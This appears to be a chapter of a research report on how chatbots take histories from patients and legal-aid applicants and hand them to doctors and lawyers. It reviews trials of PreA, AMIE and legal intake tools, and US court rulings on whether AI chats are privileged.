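The obvious remedy for missing facts is to ask for them. Lawyers' referral services ask clients, and software teams ask users whose bug reports leave out what they were doing when the program failed. Patients seem willing to answer too. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people in the US brought their own health questions to two chatbots. One asked clarifying questions in 87.7% of its first replies and the other in 8.0%, and people were more satisfied with the one that asked more often.

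In *Beyond the Waiting Room*, Li, Gross and colleagues had 33 patients at a Canadian walk-in clinic chat with what they believed was a bot before seeing the doctor. Some chatted with GPT-4, and others with a medical professional who posed as a bot and followed the same script. The professionals asked more follow-up questions, and patients found those conversations more thorough.

Neither study shows that the extra questions brought out the facts that mattered. Hua and colleagues tested that more directly by instructing the models to begin with the few questions whose answers were most likely to change the urgency, before giving any advice, and to end with a summary the patient could read to a clinician. With this instruction, no first reply gave home-care advice, and 10 of 12 conversations included a summary, compared with none without it.

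Then they replaced the fixed messages with a simulated patient who disclosed medical facts only when a model asked. In the vomiting case, before the patient volunteered that they had skipped insulin, diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. So a general instruction to ask good questions did not get the model to ask the one that mattered. The simulated patient was a language model, and real people may be harder to interview. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones did.

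A fixed list of questions would probably have revealed the diabetes. Whatever the patient had come in for, Li and colleagues' script included "Do you have any chronic medical conditions?" and a question about current medicines. The safest design is probably a short list of questions that the chatbot always asks, plus follow-up questions that depend on the answers. For the 61-year-old, the question about medicines should mention painkillers and anything else bought without a prescription.

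It is still unclear whether structured questions help. In the trial that found no improvement with ChatGPT, people who used Ada, a symptom app that asks a series of questions, raised their accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. But the improvement came mostly from recognising problems that needed no doctor, and Ada differs from ChatGPT in many other ways. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* tests this more directly. The trial of 220 people began in July 2026 and compares a standard GPT-4o chat with one that asks about the patient's history first and then answers in a fixed format.

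Asking the user for documents can also help. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings to their cases, ChatGPT Health's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, although it didn't improve for emergencies. When a user mentions a blood test, the chatbot should ask for a photo of the result.

### Keeping the carrier's words and reading them back

A chatbot can also change a fact while rewording it. In the vomiting case, the patient wrote "cant keep much down", and one model's summary for the clinician stated that the patient "can't keep fluids down", a more serious symptom that the patient never mentioned. In another case, the patient wrote "im foing to drink and sleep", meaning alcohol, but one model took this to mean water and recommended small sips. If its summary had recorded a plan to drink fluids, the doctor would have had no reason to ask about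 alcohol.

Quoting the patient next to the medical term would reveal both changes. This takes more space, so it is most useful for the main complaint, the timing and any phrase that could mean more than one thing. "Sugar problem (probably diabetes)" is only slightly longer than "diabetes", and it shows the doctor that the diagnosis is the chatbot's interpretation.

Reading the facts back to the patient before writing the document could also catch such mistakes. Laypeople may be able to use this step well, since Bean and colleagues saw participants notice that a model had misinterpreted them and steer it back to the right answer. The read-back should cover only the facts, because asking the patient to approve the chatbot's explanation too would make that explanation look confirmed.

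### Reported, asked and denied, or not asked

Three labels can show whether a symptom is missing because the patient doesn't have it or because the chatbot never asked. "Reported" means that the carrier supplied the information, "asked and denied" means that the chatbot asked and the carrier answered no, and "not asked" means that the question never came up. For the 61-year-old, part of the document might look like this:

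| Topic | Label | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Reported | "Puffed on the stairs and my ankles are up, about three weeks now" |
| Prescribed medicines | Reported | Amlodipine |
| Medicines bought without a prescription | Reported | Asked about painkillers; answered "ibuprofen, most days" |
| Chest pain | Asked and denied | "Have you had any pain or tightness in your chest?" "No" |
| Black stools, a possible sign of bleeding | Reported | "Have your stools been black or sticky?" "I haven't looked" |
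| Breathlessness when lying flat | Not asked | |
| Date of the blood test | Not asked | Photo shows low haemoglobin but no date |

The doctor can start with the last two rows, which take a few seconds to settle and could change which explanation looks most likely.

The table includes the chatbot's questions because the reliability of a denial depends on what was asked. A patient who doesn't think of ibuprofen as a medicine will honestly answer no to "Do you take any other medicines?" The patient's answer about stools, "I haven't looked," is under "reported" because recording it as a denial would falsely reassure the doctor about bleeding.

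"Not asked" is the hardest label to get right, because a model that overlooks diabetes won't ask about it or list it as "not asked." The label therefore works only if the model has to go through every topic on a fixed list. That list has to be short, since a model could name hundreds of questions it didn't ask.

A model might also record a denial for a question it never asked. Software can catch this by matching every "asked and denied" entry to a question and answer in the conversation. Nobody appears to have tested whether the three labels help doctors, although Hua and colleagues built a similar idea into their standard for a safe reply. Their example summary for the vomiting patient ends by listing glucose and ketones, the measurements that would reveal the emergency, as "not yet assessed".

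## What happened when doctors received histories taken by chatbots?

Several research teams have built chatbots that interview a patient and send the doctor a written history before the two meet. In their tests, the researchers chose the chatbot, wrote its instructions and delivered the history themselves, so no patient could forget it or show the doctor only one paragraph. A family doctor can't expect conditions this good when a patient brings in a printout from ChatGPT.

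### A referral report for specialists

The largest of these tests is a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot for patients who are about to see a hospital specialist (Tao, Zhou and Ding, Nature Medicine, 2026). It took place at two large hospitals in western China, where patients often see a specialist without first seeing a family doctor, so the specialist may start with no history.

PreA runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now out of date. It asks the patient about symptoms and history, then suggests one to three diagnoses, gives the evidence for and against each, and proposes tests. The specialist gets a structured report to read before the patient comes in. For the 61-year-old with swollen ankles, the report might list the breathlessness and swelling as evidence for heart failure, and the amlodipine as evidence against it, because amlodipine could cause the swelling by itself.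 A doctor can probably check a diagnosis faster when the evidence is listed with it, since the patient can confirm most of those facts.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go without it, and analysed the results for 2,069. The patients saw 111 specialists from 24 disciplines. Consultations averaged 4.41 minutes without PreA and 3.14 minutes, or 28.7% less, when patients had used it alone. On five-point scales, specialists rated the coordination of care at 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without it, and patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 with PreA and 3.44 without it. Help from staff made no detectable difference, so most of these patients could apparently manage the interview alone.

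The most detailed criticism of the trial comes from Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*. Basu, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, most trusts the finding that consultations were shorter, because it came from hospital and platform records. The ratings are weaker evidence because patients knew whether they had used PreA, and specialists could easily tell, since the report for control patients contained only their age and sex. Almost any structured history would look useful by comparison. Tao and colleagues report a 113% increase in care coordination, but Basu thinks the percentage exaggerates the gain and prefers to describe it as about two points on a five-point scale.

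The trial compared a full report with a nearly empty control report, so it also cannot show whether the evidence for and against each diagnosis helped, or whether a plain list of symptoms and medicines would have saved the same 76 seconds.

The time saved is also hard to interpret. Basu points out that these visits were already very short, and that a shorter visit isn't necessarily better. The figure leaves out the time patients spent answering PreA's questions, so part of the saving is work that moved from the doctor to the patient. It would also leave out any time a specialist spent reading the report before the patient came in. Specialists in the trial saw more patients per shift than matched colleagues who did not take part (28.5 against 24.8), which suggests that reading didn't use up the whole saving. But the researchers had not randomised the doctors, and those who took part may have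 worked faster anyway.

Some of the saving may have come from the interview rather than the report. Patients who have answered PreA's questions have practised telling their story and seen some possible diagnoses. In the Chinese outpatient experiment by Chen and colleagues, giving patients access to a chatbot changed what doctors prescribed, even though the chatbot sent the doctors nothing. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to let some patients use PreA but withhold the report from their specialists.

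The trial had no safety end point, which Basu considers a serious gap for a chatbot that proposes diagnoses. Basu wants future trials to count how often the chatbot leaves out an important finding, includes one without support, or anchors the doctor. Tao and colleagues compared PreA's reports with doctors' notes afterwards. The two explicitly contradicted each other in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, but a large share of cases had no doctor's note to compare. PreA's reports also scored well above the doctors' notes for quality, but that comparison counted cases in which the doctor had written nothing. Specialists' notes looked much the same with and without PreA, which the researchers found somewhat reassuring about automation bias.

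One of the trial's side experiments concerns how to design such a report. Patients, nurses, doctors and administrators from eleven provinces had helped to shape PreA's instructions. The researchers used simulated patients to compare PreA with a version also trained on local consultations. The version with the extra training gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest a needed test in 39%, much as local doctors did. Basu calls this the least rigorous part of the study. Still, it is a reason to be careful about using existing notes to teach a chatbot to write handoff documents, because it may learn to leave out what busy doctors leave out.

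### A transcript and a summary at a Boston clinic

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research chatbot that Google built for medical interviews. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes its use at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with an urgent problem that didn't need emergency care chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. The study had no control group. Schaekermann, one of the Google researchers, announced in October 2026 that The Lancet had published the study (*Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

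AMIE chose its questions based on what the patient had already told it and which diagnoses it was considering. Before it suggested any diagnosis, it summarised the facts for the patient and asked for corrections, which is a working example of a read-back. Every patient got a read-back, so the study can't show how much it improved the history.

The doctor received the full transcript, an automatic summary and the list of possible diagnoses. The researchers held back AMIE's reasoning traces and its management plan, which covered tests, treatment and follow-up. AMIE couldn't examine the patient or see their medical record.

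Eight weeks after the visits, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions read the patients' records and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's first suggestion was correct or very close for 56% of the 98 patients who had kept their appointment. One of its first three was correct for 75%, and one of its first seven for 90%. A doctor who read the whole list would therefore usually have found the right diagnosis, but along with up to six wrong ones.

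These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it depended on the judgement of a clinician who had often received AMIE's list. If the list influenced that judgement, the final diagnosis would match the list more often. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, but it was still high, and the difference could be due to chance.

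Doctors who had a chance to read the material mostly liked it. In 33 of 44 surveys, they called it helpful for preparing, and in 57% they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did during the visit. In interviews, the ten doctors who had seen the most patients in the study felt that their visits had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. They compared AMIE's work to that of a third-year medical student and often found the summary more detailed than a normal intake note.

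A handoff document should achieve this shift towards verifying, which was probably easier because the patient was there to answer questions. The doctors also noticed that these patients arrived with a clear story, whereas patients who had searched the internet tended to bring scattered information that didn't fit their case. So in Boston too, the interview may have helped as much as the document.

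In the other 16 surveys, the doctor had not had a chance to read anything beforehand. Doctors returned no survey for 38 visits, so the researchers know the doctor could read the material in only 44 of 98 cases. Part of the trouble was that AMIE had no connection to the clinic's records system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. Some doctors also complained that the material arrived outside the time they set aside for preparation, so they had to review the same patient more than once. A document that a patient brings to the appointment arrives when the doctor is thinking about that patient, but there is hardly any time to read it. The doctor may finish the summary but will rarely finish the transcript.

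The interviews sometimes corrected the clinic's information. Two people wanted to talk about something other than the reason for the visit listed in the clinic's records. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a concern about mental health, and both had to leave the study because it excluded those concerns. This is another reason for a handoff document to begin with the main problem in the patient's own words.

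A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one under the study's safety rules. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports from the Lancet version that AMIE made something up in one conversation and that five others needed additional clinical information. The earlier version of the paper describes AMIE telling a patient that an operation they had already had was still to come. One doctor rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and the patient became anxious. The same could happen with a written document, which the patient usually reads days before the doctor does.

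After each chat, the supervising physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. Nobody does this for a person who consults a chatbot at home. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without that supervision. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that Google's parent company paid for the research. The researchers write that the evidence doesn't yet support using AMIE on its own for diagnosis.

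The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual patients. People over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits there, but only 39% of participants reported being 50 or older. Participants had to use a laptop or desktop computer, and the supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had more medicines and illnesses to describe. A doctor would most like to have these patients' histories in writing. Speech might suit some of them better. In *PCP-Bot*, Rao, Chen and colleagues study a voice-based chatbot that prepares patients for primary care visits.

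### A SOAP note beside the transcript

Before building the system described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten outpatient doctors, with between 6 and 30 years of experience, for an hour each. They asked the doctors to design an ideal screen for reviewing a chatbot's interview with a patient. The doctors preferred a SOAP note that they could edit, and they also wanted to be able to read the original conversation.

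A SOAP note has four parts. The subjective part contains what the patient reports, including symptoms, past illnesses and medicines. The objective part contains measurements and observations, such as blood pressure, examination findings and test results. The assessment is the diagnosis, or a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The plan lists the next steps. The American physician Lawrence Weed devised the format to make medical records more systematic, and medical students in many countries now learn it.

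In a SOAP note about the 61-year-old, the breathlessness, the swelling, the amlodipine and the ibuprofen would go under "subjective". The low haemoglobin from the photo would go under "objective", the theory about a bleeding stomach under "assessment", and a suggestion to repeat the blood test under "plan". This order puts most of the facts before the interpretation, so a doctor can form an opinion before reading the chatbot's. But the format was made for clinicians who write about their own patients. It has no heading for unasked questions, and the subjective section can mix the patient's words with the chatbot's paraphrase. A chatbot's SOAP note would still need to quote the patient and use the labels "asked and denied" and "not asked".

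Vedadi and colleagues built a screen based on the doctors' suggestions. It shows the main complaint at the top, the transcript on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and a draft message to the patient on the right. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript, and can check any sentence in the note against the conversation beside it.

g-AMIE is a version of the chatbot AMIE that takes a patient's history but isn't supposed to give the patient any personal diagnosis or advice. It writes the subjective and objective parts of the note first, then the assessment and plan. A doctor reviews the note before deciding whether to send the message to the patient or speak to them.

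To test g-AMIE, the researchers chose medical conditions for 60 scenarios, which a laboratory specialising in simulated clinical examinations wrote for actors playing patients. The actors went through each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write a SOAP note. Experienced doctors then reviewed all the notes on the same screen without knowing who had taken the history, and other doctors rated the results.

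| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without personal medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| First diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message to the patient, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Good overall quality after the doctor's review | 68% | 35% | 43% |
| Record sufficient for later care | 80% | 53% | 75% |

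g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs that the scenario writers considered important, though it covered only 64% of them, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. The clinicians did better on the objective part of the note.

These numbers are a poor guide to how g-AMIE compares with clinicians in a real clinic. The clinicians weren't used to interviewing by text or withholding their opinions from a patient, and they had no training in either. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them. Experienced doctors could work from g-AMIE's notes in most cases without having met the patient, which is the more useful result for a handoff document.

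Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were longer. It took about 40% less time than a full consultation by text, but the consultation times came from an earlier study. That saving also depends on the review replacing the consultation. A family doctor who reads a patient's document still has to see the patient, so reading it saves time only if it shortens the visit by more than the reading time.

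Some of the reviewing doctors disliked having so few ways to contact the patient. They could approve the message or request another consultation, but they couldn't quickly ask a single question. A doctor whose patient brings the chatbot's output to an appointment can ask questions in person.

### Length and errors

g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than the clinicians' notes, and the reviewing doctors often shortened them. A typical edit removed the passage that justified the differential diagnosis. This suggests that many doctors don't want to read the chatbot's arguments, or at least don't want them in the record.

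But the shorter versions didn't get better ratings. Independent doctors compared g-AMIE's notes before and after the edits and found that the quality of the diagnosis had improved in about 7% of scenarios and worsened in 22%. The edits didn't clearly improve readability or accuracy either. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the reviewers and the raters had different purposes in mind, since a note may have to serve the next doctor, the patient and the billing department. The raters may also have wanted the arguments that the reviewers had cut. They were also judging a note's quality, whereas a doctor in clinic reads to decide what to do next and may not get to the second page.

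The researchers found no significant link between a note's length and its ratings, so a word limit may be the wrong remedy. They cite earlier work in which templates and copied text accounted for much of the length of medical notes, and shorter notes sometimes contained more relevant information. A doctor who has to prescribe something can use a long list of medicines with doses, but doesn't need three sentences about the general causes of ankle swelling, which doctors already know.

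The edits also show that doctors trusted the plan least of any part of the note. They saw a clinically important reason to change the plan in half of g-AMIE's notes, and the assessment in 37%. They often added tests or more urgent care. In the Boston study, doctors compared AMIE's management plans with those of the clinic's doctors, without knowing which was which. They rated the plans about equally safe, but found AMIE's less practical and less cost-effective. AMIE was at a disadvantage because the clinic's doctors had examined the patient and could read the record. A layperson's chatbot has the same disadvantage, and will usually have even less information about which tests a particular clinic can arrange. A handoff document could therefore leave out most of the plan with little loss.

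Rates of invented or misremembered details were similar in all three groups: 12.5% for g-AMIE, 21% for the early-career doctors and 14% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers found it hard to judge whether most of these errors could have changed the diagnosis or treatment. In one case that could have mattered, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited its supposed absence as a reason an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. If a chatbot overlooks a symptom, a list of evidence for and against each diagnosis, like PreA's, can include the same error, and the doctor could mistake it for a finding.

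The reviewing doctors consistently corrected the invented details. They had the transcript next to the note, which probably made this much easier. But a transcript contains only what came up in the conversation, so it would reveal the mistake about abdominal pain only if the patient had mentioned the pain.

### What the trials say about format

None of these studies gave doctors the same interview in two different formats. PreA's specialists had either a full report or only the patient's age and sex. In Boston, every doctor was supposed to get the same package. The g-AMIE study compared different interviewers who all used the same format. The closest comparison is between g-AMIE's notes before and after doctors edited them, but the doctors changed the content as well as the length.

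The case for the SOAP note therefore depends mainly on what ten doctors said they preferred. They may have chosen it because they use it every day, but a familiar format helps a reader who has only a few minutes. A shared format also partly solves the problem that each patient's chatbot might use a different layout. The SOAP note doesn't help a lawyer or an engineer, who would need headings from their own profession.

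Each system gives the doctor a structured account or summary along with possible diagnoses, and both Google systems add the full transcript. The similarity between the two Google systems is weak evidence for this format, because many of the same researchers worked on both. A separate team built PreA, but its developers also had to satisfy doctors who see a patient every few minutes.

A transcript of a conversation at home also differs from AMIE's interviews, which had one purpose and which patients knew their doctor would read. A conversation at home may go on for hours, change subject, and include worries about money or a partner. The 61-year-old could bring a one-page document and keep the conversation on a phone, to look up an exchange if the doctor doubts a statement. That would preserve some of the benefit of g-AMIE's screen without making the doctor read the whole conversation or the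 patient reveal it.

Researchers could test format directly and fairly cheaply by presenting the same interviews as a SOAP note, a plain summary, or a summary with the transcript. They could plant a few errors and omissions, give doctors a realistic time limit, and count how many the doctors found with each format. The test would also show whether doctors use the transcript when no time is set aside for it.

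## What does legal intake show, and who else may read the document?

Legal aid offices hear from more people than their lawyers can see, so an intake worker, who often isn't a lawyer, speaks to each applicant first. The worker checks whether the office can take the case, collects the facts, looks for deadlines and writes a summary for the lawyer.

Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) describes intake at the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, a non-profit law firm in California. Intake workers ask about immigration status, income, household size, location and type of problem, and check the answers against more than 30 rules. A tenant who qualifies then answers questions about the case, such as when the eviction notice arrived and whether the case has gone to court. The lawyer who gives the advice may never have spoken to the tenant, and so depends on the intake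 notes.

Several teams have built AI systems that handle part of legal intake. Legal staff supplied the rules or helped shape the questions for these systems, whereas a family doctor has no say in what a patient's chatbot writes. The results are therefore a fair guide to what a lawyer wants from a layperson's account.

### Can this office take the case?

*Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) describes a screening tool for tenants in Missouri. The tenant describes the problem in ordinary words, and a language model compares the description with the legal aid programme's written rules. The tenant then gets either another question or a message that they probably do or probably don't qualify. Tenants also get the programme's phone number, so they can still apply if the model is wrong.

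The researchers tested eight models on 16 invented scenarios under the rules of three programmes, which gave 384 answers. They scored the models with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. For acceptances, precision is the share of the model's acceptances that were right, and recall is the share of qualifying tenants whom the model accepted. A model that accepted everyone would have perfect recall but poor precision. The formula is

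F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the result is close to 1 only when both are high. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo did best, with a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.89 for acceptances, which gives an F1 of 0.86. Its average across acceptances, denials and follow-up questions was 0.82, while the other seven models scored between 0.56 and 0.69. The researchers had refined their instructions on GPT-4-turbo, which probably explains some of its lead. All eight models are now out of date.

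F1 gives no extra weight to the worst mistake, turning away someone who qualifies. The models made this mistake only three times, compared with 49 wrong acceptances and 83 unnecessary questions. But all three wrong denials came from the two models with the highest F1 scores, so a higher score didn't make a model safer for tenants. The other six made no wrong denials because they denied far fewer people.

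A legal aid attorney also read 11 full conversations with the tool. The attorney agreed with the overall result in 73% of them but noticed missing follow-up questions in 63%. Steenhuis and Westermann suspect that the attorney wanted enough detail to decide whether to represent the tenant, while the tool was only meant to check whether the tenant met the minimum criteria. A handoff document has to meet the attorney's standard because it goes to the person who will act on it.

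### What kind of legal problem is it?

People with a legal problem often don't know which kind of lawyer they need. Someone who can't get disability benefits, for example, is unlikely to look under "administrative law". *That's So FETCH* (Steenhuis, 2025) tested a classifier, FETCH, on 419 real messages to the Oregon State Bar's lawyer referral service. FETCH combines the answers of three cheap language models and two older methods, then shows the applicant the two most likely of 244 categories.

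FETCH scored 97.37%, but the task was easier than that suggests. Staff had labelled about 300 of the messages with only one of 15 broad areas of law, and on the others FETCH got half credit if it found the right broad area but not the exact category. GPT-5 alone scored 96.66%, so the main benefit of combining cheap models was lower cost. Four of the remaining errors were probably mistakes in the staff's labels.

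A short message can still leave out the fact that decides the category. Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, wrote 200 scenarios to test whether FETCH would ask for that fact. In one, a person wants legal help for a painful knee but doesn't mention injuring it while stocking shelves at work, which makes it a workers' compensation case. In 138 of the scenarios (69%), FETCH asked a question that would have brought out the missing fact. Within that group, the answer led FETCH to correct a wrong category 18 times and to change a correct category to a wrong one four times.

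FETCH did much worse than its average when the hidden fact was domestic violence, asking a suitable question in only two of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, the applicant asks how to separate from a partner after many disagreements but doesn't mention that the partner has cut off their access to the bank account. Steenhuis and Harvey cite specialists who recommend screening for domestic violence in every family case, and they suggest adding fixed sets of questions for such areas. The chatbots that failed to ask a vomiting patient about diabetes had the same weakness.

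FETCH also didn't always use the facts it was given. Even after a useful answer, the final category was right in only 65% of cases. In four employment scenarios, the applicant's answer mentioned a hearing before a state agency, but FETCH still filed the case under general employment law. A lawyer who saw only the category would not know about the hearing, so a handoff document should always include the applicant's answer.

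Steenhuis and Harvey first tried to improve the questions by rewriting the instructions. The pass rate, as graded by a language model, rose from 83% to 90%. But an experienced attorney mostly disliked both of the rewritten versions he or she compared, and slightly preferred the earlier one, choosing it 79 times to 64. Staff at the Oregon State Bar were happier once the researchers used GPT-5, a more capable model. Anyone who tests a handoff document should probably ask the professionals who will read it rather than rely on another model's grades.

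### A summary, a transcript and no refusals

The system that Stanford students built for the San Bernardino office comes closest to writing a handoff document. It asks a few fixed questions about eligibility, then a language model asks follow-up questions about the housing problem. Staff receive the full transcript and a structured summary of the client's details, the problem and anything urgent. The office's lawyers insisted that only a person should refuse an applicant, so the system marks doubtful cases for review.

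The system also doesn't give legal advice. If a client asks what to do about an eviction, it records the question for the lawyers and goes back to gathering facts. Consumer chatbots could do the same by ending a handoff document with the client's questions. The lawyer would learn what worries the client without having to correct a chatbot's answer first.

Early versions of the system did not ask whether the client had received court papers, and sometimes did not ask about a hearing date. These may be the most urgent facts in an eviction, because a tenant who misses a hearing can lose the home even with a strong case. The students revised the instructions until the system asked about both every time.

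They then tested it on 16 invented cases. Its eligibility decisions matched a law student's or attorney's in roughly 90% of them, and it never turned away an eligible client. It nearly always found the main legal problem but sometimes missed a second one. In one case, the client had mould in the apartment as well as an eviction notice, and the summary didn't include the possibility that the mould might support a claim against the landlord. The lawyers thought a human intake worker would probably have noticed this.

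Staff found the summaries usable and often better organised than human notes, and some thought they would save a few minutes per case. One attorney liked having a transcript, which phone interviews don't usually produce. Staff still wanted to read key facts, such as the date of an eviction notice, back to the client before relying on them. That is sensible, because the client may have got the date wrong and the transcript wouldn't show it.

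All of this evidence is early, because the students tested their own prototype with staff and volunteers playing the clients. Interviews took five to ten minutes, compared with about 15 for a phone call, but a frightened tenant typing on a phone may need much longer.

### What clients bring without being asked

These systems leave the legal conclusion to the lawyer, but a client who consults a chatbot alone may arrive with a finished analysis, like the clients whom Ippolito and Ritchie describe. Such an analysis is hard to use, partly because a client who wants to win will tend to ask how to win, and leading questions can bias the answer. The chatbot writes an argument that may leave out inconvenient facts and cite cases that don't exist. The lawyer has to work backwards from the argument to find out what happened, then explain to a hopeful client why the case is weaker than it looks.

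It isn't clear how often this happens or what it costs. No survey appears to have measured the hours lawyers spend on clients' AI analyses. Lawyers are more likely to write articles about a bad document than a helpful one, and they have a financial reason to discourage clients from replacing them with a chatbot. There is also limited evidence that lawyers sometimes use these documents. In a New York criminal case, a defendant gave his lawyers reports he had prepared with Claude, and they told the court that the reports had affected their strategy. By then, the prosecution was also trying to read the reports.

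### United States v. Heppner

US law offers two main ways to keep such a document from an opponent. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares because they expect a lawsuit or prosecution. A person can lose either protection by showing the material to the wrong people, which lawyers call waiver.

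Bradley Heppner, a company executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents that recorded his conversations with Claude. He had prepared them after learning he was the target of the investigation, and they set out a possible defence. His lawyers argued that he had created them in order to talk to counsel, had put in information from counsel, and had later shared the results with counsel.

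The judge, Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read them. He gave three reasons why privilege did not apply:

- Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and a lawyer.
- The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
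- Heppner did not use Claude to obtain legal advice. Because he acted on his own initiative, the question was whether he meant to get advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any.

Rakoff thought the third point was perhaps harder to decide. Heppner's lawyers conceded that they "did not direct" him to use Claude. The judge wrote that if they had, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, as an outside professional can when a lawyer needs help. Heppner could not make the documents privileged by sharing them with his lawyers afterwards.

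The lawyers had not asked for these documents, which also defeated the claim to work-product protection. In Rakoff's view, that protection exists to shield a lawyer's thinking, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

Heppner's lawyers said that the documents contained information they had given him. Rakoff answered in a footnote that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege when he typed it into Claude. On that reasoning, Ritchie's client, who pasted legal advice into a free chatbot, may have given up the protection for the advice as well as for the chatbot's reply.

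Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded an AI company for courts, argue in a journal article that the ruling misunderstands what a chatbot is, because the machine is not a party to the conversation. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling against them. Rakoff had already considered a similar comparison of chatbots to online word processors. He replied that using a word processor doesn't make a text privileged either, and that privilege depends on a trusting relationship between people.

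### Rulings that went the other way

Other courts soon disagreed, at least about work product. The main rulings appear in two law firms' reviews, Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) and Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, and in Costello and Tierney's article *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026).

| Ruling in 2026 | Who used the chatbot | Did the court protect the material? |
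|---|---|---|
| Warner v. Gilbarco, Michigan, February | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes |
| United States v. Heppner, New York, February | A defendant whose lawyers had not asked for it | No |
| Morgan v. V2X, Colorado, March | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes, but the plaintiff had to name the chatbot |
| Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive, Texas, June | A company executive | Mostly |
| Shealy v. Seaside, Massachusetts, June | The partner of a plaintiff who had a lawyer | No |
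| Fontainebleau v. Boteach, Florida, October | A defendant in a defamation case | Only where the defendant can justify it for a particular document |

The Warner ruling came the same day Rakoff announced his decision in court. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) explains the Michigan court's reasoning that people waive work-product protection only if they show the material to an opponent or make it likely that an opponent will get it. The court wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", so typing something into ChatGPT was not a waiver.

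One way to reconcile Warner with Heppner is that people without a lawyer do their own legal preparation, so their chats contain the kind of thinking the protection exists to shield. The Colorado court distinguished Heppner partly on this ground. This makes the Texas ruling harder to explain, because the chats belonged to a company executive. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that the judge read the chats privately and expressly disagreed with Heppner. Texas also has a broad work-product rule. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the executive still had to identify every document from the other side that he had put into ChatGPT, because a court order restricted the use of some of them.

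Shealy matters to anyone who gets help from family. The plaintiff emailed loan documents to his girlfriend, who ran them through ChatGPT and sent back a draft letter, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026). His lawyer was not involved. The judge ordered him to hand over the emails and the ChatGPT documents, even though the couple had prepared them with a lawsuit in mind.

In October, the Florida court held that work-product protection can apply to AI chats even when no lawyer directed them, but that the defendant must show that he prepared each document for litigation. Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats* reports that the hotel may obtain some of the chats because they could show whether the defendant intended to harm it.

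As of late 2026, a client in the United States should not expect attorney-client privilege to cover a conversation with a public chatbot. Work-product protection is more likely to apply, especially for people who have no lawyer. A memo from the Utah State Bar (2026) warns that clients who have a lawyer and use AI without the lawyer's direction risk losing both protections. The rulings in the table all come from trial courts and don't bind other courts. Baker Donelson found no appellate review as of the summer, so a higher court could still change much of this.

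### Warning the client before the text exists

A chatbot should warn the user about who else may read the conversation as soon as they mention a dispute, an accident or an investigation, and before it asks for details. A warning at the bottom of the finished document comes too late, because the provider already has the facts the user typed. Deleting the conversation may make things worse, since courts can punish people who destroy evidence when they expect a lawsuit.

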